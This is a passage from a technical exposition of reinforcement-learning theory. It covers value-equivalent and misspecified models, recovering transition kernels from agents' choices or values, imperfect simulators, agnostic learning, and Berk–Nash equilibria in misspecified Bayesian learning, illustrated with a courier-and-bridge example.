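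The number of episodes is of the order of (SAH⁴/ε²)(ln(1/δ) + S), or about 1.6×10¹⁰/ε² in the example. Because S is much larger than ln(1/δ), reducing δ from 5% to one in twenty million requires only 13% more episodes.

### Safety requirements that come after the data

Suppose a delivery firm collects data to shorten its routes, and is later required to keep the time its vans spend in certain streets very low. The expected time a policy spends there is its value under a new reward function, which is 1 in those streets and 0 elsewhere. To check the requirement, the planner needs accurate values for a reward that the firm didn't have in mind when it collected the data.

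The old data may be inadequate for a new requirement in two ways. The vans may hardly ever have visited the places that now matter, and no analysis can make up for this. The requirement may also depend on the data. If it comes from a new law whose drafters never saw the data, it is like one more reward fixed in advance. For the same data, covering it as well as the original task adds at most ln 2, or 0.7, to the logarithm in the error bound. But safety reviewers often look at what a learned policy would do and then write rules about whatever worries them. Such a rule depends on the sample, just as the value function of the chosen policy does, so a bound for one fixed function no longer covers it. With 100 states, covering every set of forbidden states that a reviewer might name adds 100 ln 2, or 69, to the logarithm.

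A late safety requirement is therefore more like the adversarial reward in reward-free exploration than like a second task. Jin and colleagues show that, with enough reward-free data, the learned model estimates the value of every policy from the start of an episode to within ε, under every reward. The same model can then be used to pursue the original goal and to check the new limit. But ε must be smaller than the risk the limit permits, so strict limits on rare events require a lot of data.

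Naming the requirements before collecting data requires less data. A list of a thousand possible limits adds less than 7 to the logarithm, and most of them may turn out not to matter. The list cannot cover a hazard that nobody thought of.

### Wrong models that give the right values

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, for every policy and value function in those sets, they give the same immediate reward plus expected next value at every state. Grimm and co-authors introduced the term in 2020 to argue that a planner's model should use its limited capacity to represent the distinctions that affect values. Farahmand and co-authors had already proposed value-aware learning, which trains a model to keep the error in expected next value, |(P̂−P)V|, small for the value functions a planner may use, instead of making the observed transitions as likely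 as possible.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, illustrate the idea with a maze that has a reward of 1 at the exit. The best value of a square is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the exit. A model that confuses two squares at the same distance from the exit still predicts every value correctly, so the mistake is harmless for getting out of the maze. It would matter if only one of the two squares were next to a stairwell and a robot using the model were later told to keep away from stairs.

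A single task constrains only a small part of the transition model. A row of the model with S possible next states has S−1 unknown probabilities, since they must add up to 1. One value function supplies one equation, which requires the probabilities to give the right expected next value. With 100 possible next states, this usually leaves 98 dimensions in which the row can be wrong without affecting the plan. One reward therefore needs little data, but the resulting model may be useless for another reward.

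In the earlier variant where stranded couriers still earn 1 a day, a model with p = 0 is value equivalent to the true process for every policy. Suppose the firm then decides that at most 1% of its couriers may be stranded within a hundred days. The model predicts that none will be, but 63% of those who take the bridge every day will be stranded. Nobody could have found this error by checking the model's earnings predictions, because they were exact.

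A value-equivalent model is therefore a reasonable choice for a system with one purpose that will not change and rewards that already account for every harm its owner cares about. I would not rely on one for a system that has to pass a safety review later.

### What competence at many tasks reveals

Each additional task rules out some wrong models. Is an agent that does well at enough tasks bound to have the right one? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that it is, up to an error that depends on how difficult the tasks are. They consider an agent that receives a goal and then acts. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ (not the δ of the confidence bounds) if its chance of achieving each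 goal is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))).

The proof shows how to estimate the probability P from the agent's choices. The agent must repeatedly go to a state s and take action a. It can commit either to ending up in s′ at most r times in a given number of tries or to ending up there more than r times. A good agent commits to the more likely alternative. As r increases, it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the median number of successes, and the median divided by the number of tries is approximately P. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which adds to the error in the estimate.

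The result requires an environment in which every state can be reached from every other, so we assume that rescuers eventually bring every stranded courier home. If the bridge fails with probability 0.01 and the agent has a failure rate of 10% on goals of 100 subgoals, the error bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that an agent this competent believes the bridge never fails. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would require goals of about 22,000 subgoals.

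The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the true uncertainty might be smaller. In the proof's own test, an agent that believes the risk is zero always bets on "at most r" failures. For r = 0 it wins only if there are no failures, which has probability 0.475 in 74 crossings, against 0.525 for the opposite bet. The agent's chance of winning is therefore within 10% of the best possible, and for larger r its bet is the right one. An agent unaware of a 1% risk thus passes every such test of up to 74 crossings and fails at 75. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not have learned the rare transitions.

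At the other extreme, an agent's goals may concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues show that even if the agent performs perfectly on such goals, we can infer nothing definite about any transition probability from its performance. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If "left" is better than "right", their probabilities of success could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.51 and 0.50.

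They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract a model from a capable agent, though the average error can be low even when the errors on rare transitions are large.

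Letcher and colleagues recover the kernel from an agent's values instead of its choices. Suppose the agent has learned, for each of several goals, how valuable every action is in every state. Let Q(s,a) be the list of these values at one pair, with one entry per goal. Let M be a table with one row per goal and one column per next state, whose entries give the reward for arriving in that state plus the discounted value from there on. The recursion for values then says

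M · P(·|s,a) = Q(s,a).

This is the equation a planner uses to compute values from P, but here we solve it for P given the values. It has exactly one solution if the columns of M are linearly independent, which requires at least as many goals as states. Almost any choice of that many reward functions meets this condition. In the variant where stranded couriers are still paid, the columns for "home" and "stranded" are identical, so the equation determines only the combined probability of the two states.

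Fewer goals are enough when the environment is simpler. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a single goal nearly always suffices, because the learner only has to find the one next state whose value fits. If each state-action pair leads to at most N states, N−1 goals generally suffice when the learner knows which states they are, and 2N−1 when it does not. Some environments with four or more states require goals with different reward functions, because nobody could recover their kernel from just one, even given the values of all policies at all discount factors.

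The values an agent learns are never exact. Let ε be the largest error at any pair, added up over the goals. The L1 error of the recovered row is then at most a multiple of ε, and the multiple is large if the columns of M are nearly dependent. No method can guarantee an error below (1+γ)ε/2 in the worst case. The bound is simplest when there is one goal for reaching each state and all the values belong to the same policy, in which case

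L1 error ≤ 4ε/(1−2ε), for ε below 1/2.

The courier would have made the right choice if the L1 error at the bridge had been below 0.015. For this bound to guarantee that, ε must be at most about 0.0037. Values can be as large as 100, so few agents trained in practice would meet that standard.

In experiments, recovery worked much better than the bounds suggest. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the tip of Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, to four positions. The agent's values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of only 0.00012. One possible reason is that an error shared by all states nearly cancels in the recursion. If every value is too high by 10 and γ = 0.99, the two sides of the equation differ by only 0.1. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model came close to the best possible return on three goals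 the agent had never seen, including reaching a given joint velocity. Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns almost always had more accurate models.

In versions of FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough for nearly perfect recovery when moves were deterministic, four when there was wind, and twenty when the agent could be teleported at random. Reacher and MountainCar (where an underpowered car must climb a hill) are deterministic, so these experiments do not show whether the method can recover a small probability of disaster.

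The MountainCar results also show that checking one model against another can miss most of their errors. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four goals for the car's position and another on four goals for its speed. The models recovered from the two agents were almost identical, with a normalised squared error of 0.00017 between them. Both were about 42 times further from the truth than from each other, so they shared most of their errors.

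## When no available model is correct: error that more data does not remove

A large MDP has too many state-action pairs for a learner to estimate a separate row for each, so learners use models with far fewer parameters, such as a neural network or a formula based on a few state features. The models a learner can get by adjusting those parameters form its model class. The class is misspecified if it does not contain the true kernel.

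### Two measures of misspecification

The worst-case misspecification of a class is the smallest number τ such that some model in the class has an L1 error of at most τ at every state-action pair. The average misspecification is the smallest average L1 error that any model in the class achieves under a given distribution over pairs, usually that of the data. It never exceeds the worst-case misspecification. Both are errors of the best model in the class, and the learner may end up with a different one.

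Suppose wind blows over the courier's bridge on a random half of mornings. A crossing strands the courier with probability 0.001 in calm weather and 0.05 in wind. The courier sees the weather before setting out, but every model in the class gives the bridge a single failure probability p. Earlier couriers disliked the wind, so 99% of the logged crossings were in calm weather.

Maximum likelihood then gives the overall failure rate in the log, p = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149. A Bayesian learner with the same model class would converge on the same p. This model's L1 error is about 0.001 in calm weather and 0.097 in wind, which averages 0.0019 over the logged crossings. The model with the smallest worst-case error has p = 0.0255, halfway between the two true risks. Its error is 0.049 in either weather, so its average error over the log is about 25 times larger. Testing both models on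 held-out crossings would favour p = 0.00149 just as strongly, because those crossings would include equally few windy mornings.

With p = 0.00149, daily crossing has a value of 87.1 under the model, so the courier crosses in all weather, but the true value of that policy is 28.4. With p = 0.0255, the courier would take the road, which is worth 80. The best policy is to cross only in calm weather, which is worth 85.8, but no model in the class would lead the courier to choose it. A longer log would not change these results unless it contained a larger share of windy crossings.

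### When the new policy visits other places than the data

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how large this error can get in regression, where the learner predicts a number such as the expected value of the next state. The paper assumes that some function in the class is within ε of the truth at every input, and that the new distribution has a finite coverage ratio C relative to the data.

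With unlimited data, least squares finds a function whose average squared error is at most ε², because the class contains one that good. Moving to the new distribution can multiply this error by C, giving Cε². Amortila and colleagues show that this can happen even with a class of only two functions. Suppose C = 100 and ε = 0.01. One function is off by 0.01 everywhere. The other is exactly right on 99% of the data and off by slightly less than 0.1 on the remaining 1%. Its average squared error is slightly below 0.0001, so least squares selects it. If the new policy spends all its time in that 1%, the selected function's squared error there is almost 0.01, which is almost a hundred times that of the other function.

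The size of a typical error thus grows by a factor of √C, which would be about 22 for the courier's original log, with its coverage ratio of 502.5. Amortila and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and co-authors that maximum likelihood can also stay wrong under a new distribution however much data it gets, although in that example no model in the class is close to the truth everywhere.

Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares functions only where they clearly differ. It picks the function f that minimises

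max over g of the average of 1{|f(x)−g(x)| ≥ 3ε} · [(f(x)−y)² − (g(x)−y)²],

where x is an input in the data, y is the observed outcome and the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the two functions differ by only 0.01 on most of the data, so those points drop out. On the neglected 1% they differ by at least 0.09, and there the function that is off by 0.01 everywhere wins easily.

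The same reasoning works for any class. Wherever a function f differs from the uniformly good function by at least 3ε, f is at least 2ε from the truth, while the good function is within ε. With enough data, the good function therefore cannot lose a comparison, and slightly better predictions elsewhere cannot offset another function's large error in one place. The squared error under the new distribution is then at most 17ε² plus a term of order C·ln(N/δ)/n, for a class of N functions and n data points.

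The factor C now multiplies only an error that shrinks with more data. But the guarantee requires the worst-case misspecification to be small. If the class is accurate only on average over the data, it may contain only the function that is badly wrong on 1% of them, and no method that picks from the class can then avoid that error. Even when the worst-case misspecification is small, the method's bound is smaller than that of least squares only for C above 17. Amortila and colleagues say that the optimisation does not appear to be computationally tractable.

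Disagreement-based regression would not help the courier on windy mornings. The best single p is wrong by 0.0245 in either weather, and the method ignores any disagreement smaller than 0.0735, so all values of p between 0.001 and 0.05 are equally acceptable. The method could return 0.00149 again. Errors of that size matter here because the courier's decision changes at a risk of 0.0025, though they are harmless in many regressions.

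For planning from logged data, the method reduces the part of the policy loss due to misspecification from the order of ε√C/(1−γ) to ε/(1−γ). The functions in the class now predict action values, the expected total reward after each action in each state. The class must contain a function that satisfies the recursion for optimal values to within ε at every state-action pair, and a close match for every one-step update of its own members. An update is the reward plus the discounted best predicted value at the next state. C must also bound the coverage ratio of every policy that the class can produce. A learner with a separate table entry for every pair would avoid misspecification, but the amount of data it needs would grow with the number of states.

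### Linear models and the factor √d

The error from misspecification can grow even when the learner chooses its own data. A linear model describes each action by d numbers, called features, and predicts the action's reward as a weighted sum of them. Let ε be the largest error, over all actions, of the best weighted sum.

Suppose the learner measures d actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, then predicts the reward of an action whose features all equal 1/√d. The prediction is the sum of the d measured rewards divided by √d. If every measured reward is ε higher than the best weights would give, the prediction is too high by d·ε/√d = ε√d. With 100 features, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.1. Measuring the new action would reveal the mistake, but there are 2^d such actions, one for each choice of plus and minus signs, and the learner cannot measure them all.

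Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that finding a good policy can take exponentially many samples even when a linear model is nearly right everywhere. Their example is a binary tree in which one leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The learner knows the whole tree except for the position of the reward. If reaching a leaf takes 20 left-or-right choices, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, and the learner has to try about half of them on average.

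We can describe each leaf by d features that form a random unit vector. Such vectors are almost perpendicular when d is large. If d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε², there are k unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most ε in absolute value. For this tree and ε = 0.1, about 11,100 features are enough. If the weights equal the features of the rewarding leaf, the linear model predicts exactly 1 there and between −0.1 and 0.1 at every other leaf. So wherever the reward is, some linear model has a worst-case error of at most 0.1. But the features were drawn without regard to the reward, so they don't help the learner find it, and it still has to try about 524,000 leaves.

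The argument works with almost any random choice of features, but it depends on how much loss the learner will accept. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, replied that a learner can always get within about ε√d of the best reward by measuring only a few actions, at most 4d ln ln d + 16. The learner chooses these actions by optimal experimental design, a statistical method that limits how much measurement errors can add up in any prediction. It then fits the weights by least squares and picks the action with the highest prediction. Every prediction is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward, so the loss is at most about twice that.

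With 1,000 features, this means at most 7,747 measurements for a loss of about 91ε, regardless of the number of actions. For some sets of features, the needle argument gives a lower limit of ½ exp((d−1)ε²/(8δ²)) measurements to guarantee a loss of δ. Guaranteeing a loss below 2ε would then take at least 1.8 × 10¹³ measurements. Once δ reaches ε√d, the lower limit falls below 1 and no longer restricts the number of measurements.

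Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain why both results can be true. With enough features, even random ones, some weighted sum will come close to any rewards. A small ε is therefore evidence that the features are informative only if d is small too. For the tree, the needle argument applies when ε√d is at least 10.5. Van Roy and Dong's guarantee of fast learning, for a permitted loss of a quarter, applies when ε√d is below 0.01. Neither result covers the range in between, although Van Roy and Dong expect fast learning to be possible in part of it. In practice, a good fit from a network whose last layer has thousands of features is weak evidence that the learner can find the best action quickly.

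The factor √d does not appear in ordinary prediction. Lattimore and colleagues note that if new cases come from the same distribution as the data, the average squared error is of the order of d/n + ε², with nothing multiplying ε². The factor appears in planning because a planner searches for the action with the highest prediction, and the model may be least accurate for that action.

In an MDP, a long horizon magnifies this error. If the features approximate the action values of every policy to within ε at every state-action pair, Lattimore and colleagues guarantee a policy loss of the order of ε√d/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.99 and 100 features, guaranteeing a loss of about 1 requires an ε of about 0.00001 and about 10²⁰ simulator samples, before constants and logarithms. The number of samples does not depend on the number of states, but it is still impractically large. They believe that the factor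 1/(1−γ)² cannot be improved.

A guarantee about a misspecified transition kernel should use the L1 error of whole rows. Du and colleagues extend their result to linear models of the kernel, but assume only that each individual probability is within a small distance of the truth. This condition is weak because two rows that spread their probability evenly over separate sets of 50 next states differ by only 0.02 in any one entry, yet the L1 distance between them is 2, the maximum. Du and colleagues point out that earlier algorithms find a good policy from a polynomial number of samples if the linear model is close in total variation at every state-action pair.

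Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) recount a result by Weisz and co-authors that learning can require exponentially many samples even without misspecification of the optimal action values, when these are exactly linear in the features. The number of samples needed depends partly on whether the features fit the action values of only the optimal policy or of all policies.

But extra structure can remove the amplification. According to a 2023 result by Dong and Yang, if the rewards depend on only a few of the d features, a polynomial number of samples is enough for a loss of the order of ε. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2025) builds on this result. Lattimore and colleagues had been only modestly optimistic that sparsity would help.

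The needle argument also shows why Amortila and colleagues need data on every pair their policies may visit. A weaker condition on the data only bounds how much the prediction errors of functions in the class can grow under a new policy. For linear models, this means the data must cover every direction in feature space. Under this weaker condition, any method whose data requirement does not grow with the number of states cannot avoid amplifying the error by the square root of the coverage constant.

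### Small errors everywhere

Sometimes the learner is given a simulator built by somebody else instead of choosing a model. If every row of the simulator has an L1 error of at most τ, the simulation lemma limits the policy loss to the order of τ/(1−γ)². Jia and Lan (2026), in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a loss of this order with a planning method that changes the policy gradually, and they also bound the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the truly optimal one. This bound is useful if the learner later continues training in the real environment, because the best actions keep some probability and the learner can rediscover them, whereas ordinary value iteration may rule them out completely. However, the bound is loose. It is of the order of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, and with a KL divergence of 100 the best action's probability could be as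 low as e^−100.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that are penalized for departing from a reference policy, as language models are when developers fine-tune them on human feedback. The learner maximizes the expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single decision, the best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(ηR), where R is the action's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

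If the estimated reward is wrong by at most ζ at every action, the product and the rescaling each change by at most a factor of e^(ηζ), so no action's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ηζ). For η = 1 and ζ = 0.1, that is a change of at most about 22%, whereas a planner without the penalty might switch to a different action. A weaker penalty (larger η) protects less, and at η = 50 with the same ζ, the factor is about 22,000.

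For such single decisions, Hong and colleagues define misspecification as the largest error, over all pairs of situation and action, that the best function in the class makes in predicting the reward. For decisions over several steps, the class must contain, for each value update the algorithm actually computes, a function within ζ of that update at every pair. This condition is weaker than requiring such a function for every conceivable update, but it is still a worst-case condition over pairs. The algorithms add ζ to their exploration bonuses, so the learner has to know the size of its misspecification in advance. It can seldom determine that size from data alone for pairs it has hardly visited.

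### Large errors at a few pairs

A simulator may also be almost exactly right everywhere except at a handful of state-action pairs. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, proves that even if only one pair is wrong, a learner that does not know which one may need, in the worst case, a number of real episodes that grows with the number of states, as it would without a simulator.

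Suppose a long wall with one open gate separates an agent from a reward in a grid, but the simulator shows the wall as solid. The simulator is wrong at only one state-action pair, the step through the gate, yet every plan made in it has a value of 0. The agent can only try the wall one square at a time, as it would without the simulator. A simulator that shows a gate in the wrong place, which anyone could produce by guessing, is no better. The agent walks there, finds the way blocked, and is again left with a simulator in which the wall is solid.

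Jiang therefore requires the simulator to be always optimistic. If one corrects any subset of its wrong state-action pairs, the best policy in the corrected simulator must still appear at least as valuable as the best policy in reality. The learner plans in the simulator, tries the plan in the real environment and compares the returns. If the real return is close to the predicted one, the plan must be nearly optimal. If it is much lower, the plan must have visited wrong pairs fairly often, and the learner collects data until it can replace the simulator's transition probabilities for one of those pairs with observed frequencies and plan again.

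With N wrong pairs and episodes of H steps with a total reward of at most 1, this takes about

N(N + ln(1/δ))H⁴/ε³ episodes,

up to logarithmic factors that do not involve the number of states or actions. As with a single known reward, the learner needs only the right expected values, here for the optimal value functions of the partly corrected simulators. There are at most 2^N of these, so a union bound over them adds only a term proportional to N.

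The bound is still too large for most uses. With three wrong pairs, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is about 2.9 billion episodes, far more than it would take to try a thousand squares of wall one by one. The model must also be very accurate on the remaining pairs, since a pair counts as wrong if its total variation error exceeds ε/(10H²), here 0.000025. Jiang shows that one can relax this definition to count only errors that affect the relevant value functions, but concedes that a large problem with few wrong pairs may be unrealistic.

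If the simulator is too complicated to edit, the learner can end a simulated episode whenever it reaches a pair it has found to be wrong. This treats everything beyond that pair as worthless, so the learner may miss a good policy that passes through it. In the same example, the bound falls to about 7 million episodes, but the policy it guarantees may be worse. If the simulator is not always optimistic, both methods still have a guarantee, relative to the lowest optimal value among the partly corrected simulators. The learner must also consult the simulator before deciding where to collect data, because Jiang proves that data collected without regard to the simulator cannot give a comparable saving, even if the simulator is always optimistic.

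The courier's original model, with p = 0 at the bridge, meets the optimism condition. The best policy is worth 100 under this model and 80, the true optimum, after the model is corrected. Jiang's method would therefore find the error, but some couriers would be stranded in the process. A model that wrongly treated a safe bridge as deadly would violate the condition. The courier would take the road, earn exactly what the model predicted and never discover the mistake. This second error is much safer, although the theory of efficient learning has to exclude it.

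### Comparing policies instead of models

A learner can also do without a nearly correct model. In agnostic reinforcement learning, it starts with a set of policies and tries to do almost as well as the best one in the set, even if that policy is poor. The guarantee does not depend on any measure of misspecification. Li's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studies how much data this takes.

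If the learner can restart a simulator of the true process at will, the answer depends on what Li calls the spanning capacity of the policy set. Roughly, this is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in the set could reach at any one step in any deterministic process. A set of two policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right, can reach at most two pairs at any step. The set of all policies for 20 left-or-right choices can reach about a million. Without restarts, a small spanning capacity is not enough, and Li needs a further assumption about how the policies in the set overlap.

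An easy environment does not necessarily help either. Li constructs a case in which one fixed distribution of data would cover every policy well, yet the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the horizon. Methods that learn values can use such coverage, but they must assume that their class of value functions is nearly correct.

In the example of the windy mornings, the courier's models that ignored the weather could lead to only two policies, taking the road every day or taking the bridge every day. An agnostic learner would try the bridge in all weather and find that it earns 28.4 on average, compared with 80 for the road. By Hoeffding's inequality, six independent trials are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the road is better. The learner would avoid the mistake that maximum likelihood made with unlimited data, without having a correct model. But a courier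 who crosses the bridge every morning has a 92% chance of being stranded within a hundred days, so five or six of the six trials would probably end with the courier stranded.

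## A Bayesian learner whose model is wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over many models and shifts probability towards those that best predict its observations. It can still be misspecified. If the prior gives the true model zero probability, the posterior does too, because Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by some factor.

### Where the beliefs settle

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that the belief of a learner whose model is wrong ends up confined to a set of models, which Berk calls the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations, these are the models with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, as Ghosh (2025) explains in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the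 probabilities they gave it. The logarithm of this ratio averages to the difference between the two models' KL divergences, so the odds in favour of the closer model grow exponentially. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

In the earlier example of the bridge with windy mornings, a courier might consider only two models, one in which the risk is always 0.001, as in calm weather, and one in which it is always 0.05, as in windy weather. If 99% of the crossings in the log were in calm weather, 100 crossings would typically favour the 0.001 model by about 85 to 1. If the earlier couriers had crossed in all weather, with wind on half the mornings, 100 crossings would typically favour the 0.05 model by about 160 to 1. The bridge and the prior are the same in both cases,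 so the difference comes entirely from when the earlier couriers chose to cross.

If several models fit equally well, the belief may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, mention a learner who thinks a fair coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a random walk, and the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one wrong answer and nearly certain of the other.

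### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In an MDP, the best-fitting model depends on the learner's own policy. Suppose a delivery firm replaces stranded couriers and pools their records. From its log, the firm concludes that the risk is 0.001, so it sends couriers over the bridge in all weather. Half the new crossings are in wind, so the evidence begins to favour 0.05, and the firm eventually switches to the road. After that there are no more crossings to learn from, and the firm never discovers that crossing only in calm weather is best.

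Esponda and Pouzo study where this kind of process can come to rest. Their subjective MDP is an ordinary MDP together with a set of kernels P_θ that the agent considers possible, one for each value of a parameter θ. For a distribution m over state-action pairs, they measure how badly a model fits by

K(m,θ) = Σ m(s,a) · KL(P(·|s,a) ‖ P_θ(·|s,a)), with the sum over all pairs.

A strategy σ and a distribution m form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over the parameters that meets these conditions:

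- **Optimality:** σ is optimal in the MDP whose kernel is the average of the P_θ under μ.
- **Best fit:** μ gives probability 1 to the set of parameters that minimise K(m,θ).
- **Stationarity:** m is a long-run distribution over pairs that σ produces under the true kernel.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions, the parameter set is closed and bounded, the kernels vary continuously with θ, and every θ has parameters arbitrarily close to it that give positive probability to every transition that can really happen.

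The best-fit condition measures accuracy on average, weighting each state-action pair by how often the agent visits it in the long run. A pair that the strategy never visits has weight zero in K, so the agent may believe anything about it. The courier who never crosses a safe bridge because of a mistaken belief that it is deadly is therefore in equilibrium. This can happen even when the model is correctly specified, and the whole policy loss then comes from undervaluing alternatives. Esponda and Pouzo show that equilibrium behaviour is optimal if the model is correctly specified and the best-fitting parameters also agree about the pairs the agent does not visit.

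*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) gives an example in which most of the beliefs an agent can settle on are wrong. The average outcome is 10 + 10x, where x is the action. The agent knows that the relationship is linear but doesn't know the two coefficients, and its best action equals the slope. Suppose it believes that the intercept is 34 and the slope is 6. It chooses x = 6 and expects an average outcome of 34 + 36 = 70, which matches the true average of 10 + 60 = 70. Its observations therefore don't contradict its belief, although the best action is 10. For every other slope in the permitted range, there is also an intercept that makes the expected and true averages match. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), extends the equilibrium concept to agents that follow more general decision rules.

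The equilibrium concept is much weaker when outcomes are irreversible. If a stranded courier stays stranded, the only long-run distribution under daily crossing puts all its weight on being stranded. It gives no weight to the bridge, and so none to the crossing that stranded the courier. Daily crossing is therefore an equilibrium for a courier who believes the risk is 0.001, whatever the true risk.

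### The worker who accepts too little

Esponda and Pouzo's job-search example shows how a best-fitting model can mislead. A worker sees a wage offer w between 0 and 1 and accepts or rejects it. The state of the economy z is then drawn afresh. An employed worker loses the job with probability φ(z). Anyone now out of work gets a new offer with probability λ(z), with the wage drawn from a known distribution F. Job losses are more common when offers are scarce, so the covariance of φ and λ is negative. The worker knows everything except λ, and wrongly assumes it is a constant θ.

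Let φ̄ and λ̄ be the average probabilities and let G(w) be the expected amount by which a random offer exceeds w, counting offers below w as zero. With discount factor γ, the worker's best plan is to accept any wage above a threshold w that solves

w(1−γ+γφ̄) = γθ(1−φ̄)·G(w).

A higher θ means a higher threshold, since a worker who expects offers soon can afford to wait.

The worker learns about θ only when out of work. After a period without a job, the chance of an offer is λ̄ on average. Just after a job loss it is only E[φλ]/φ̄, because job losses happen mostly in bad times. If the worker spends a share m₀ of periods without a job and m₁ in work, the best-fitting parameter is

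θ = (m₀λ̄ + m₁E[φλ]) / (m₀ + m₁φ̄).

The shares depend on the threshold. Substituting the long-run shares that Esponda and Pouzo derive simplifies this to

θ = λ̄ / (1 − (1−F(w))·Cov(φ,λ)/φ̄).

θ is below λ̄ because the covariance is negative. A worker who rejected every offer would have an unbiased estimate, because they would never have a job to lose. In equilibrium, the threshold is optimal given θ, and θ fits the observations that the threshold produces.

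A worker who knew the true process would instead use the threshold w* that solves

w*(1−γ+γφ̄) = γ(λ̄ − E[φλ])·G(w*).

Suppose good and bad times are equally likely. In good times the worker loses a job with probability 0.02 and gets an offer with probability 0.8. In bad times those probabilities are 0.18 and 0.2. Let wages be uniform between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95. The average chance of an offer is 0.5, but just after a job loss it is 0.26. The equilibrium belief is θ = 0.44, and the worker accepts any wage above 0.426, whereas the correct threshold is 0.457.

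Two mistakes contribute to this. The worker overlooks that job losses tend to come when new offers are rare, which makes taking a job less attractive. With this mistake alone, the worker would use a threshold of 0.448 even with θ = 0.5. Pessimism about offers accounts for the rest. An unemployed worker's expected discounted earnings fall by only about 0.1%, because small changes in a threshold near its best value have little effect. The courier's loss is not kept small in this way, because the courier chooses between two very different routes.

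The preprint's monopolist chooses between a low and a high price without realising that a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely. The monopolist may charge too much because it overlooks that high prices reduce future sales. But for some parameters it charges too little, because it misses that a high price does relatively better after a recent sale. Always charging the low price is also an equilibrium, supported by the monopolist's belief that nobody would buy at the high one.

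The investor decides how much income to save, and wrongly treats the desire to consume as independent of productivity. When the two rise together, the investor saves more in periods when productivity is low. The returns then look worse than they are, so the investor saves too little. If the two move in opposite directions, the investor saves too much.

Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, the published version of the same paper, add a case in which no single action is stable. High effort always makes a task succeed, while low effort succeeds more often after a success than after a failure, a dependence the agent ignores. Suppose a success is worth 1, high effort reduces the payoff by 0.3, and low effort succeeds 80% of the time after a success but 10% after a failure. An agent that almost always chooses high effort finds that low effort succeeds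 about 80% of the time, so it switches to low effort. If it always chooses low effort, only a third of its tasks succeed, so it switches back. In equilibrium it chooses low effort on about 48% of tasks, regardless of the last result, and earns 0.70 per task. Choosing high effort only after a failure would earn 0.78.

### Why experimentation can have negative value

An equilibrium describes an agent with a fixed belief, but a real Bayesian agent also plans for what it may learn. Esponda and Pouzo define the value of experimentation as the agent's expected future value if it will update its belief minus its expected future value if it will not.

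This value is never negative in a static problem, where only the belief carries over from one period to the next, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned. It can be negative in a dynamic problem, as the preprint shows with an investor facing a hidden number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Option A pays 1 if the number is 0, option B pays 1 if it is 1, and a safe option pays 2/3. Choosing any of these ends the game. The investor can instead pay 1/3 to continue, arriving next period in state A if the number is 1 or state B if it is 0. In either state, the investor then chooses between a safe 2/3 and a risky investment that pays three times what the option with the same letter would have paid.

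The risky investment is always worthless, since the investor reaches state A only when option A pays nothing, and likewise for B. An investor who updates knows that arriving in either state will reveal that the investment is worthless. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth −1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.27, and the safe option is better. An investor with a fixed belief of one half values the risky investment at 1.5 in either state, so continuing seems to be worth 1.02. The value of experimentation is 2/3 − 1.5, or about −0.83.

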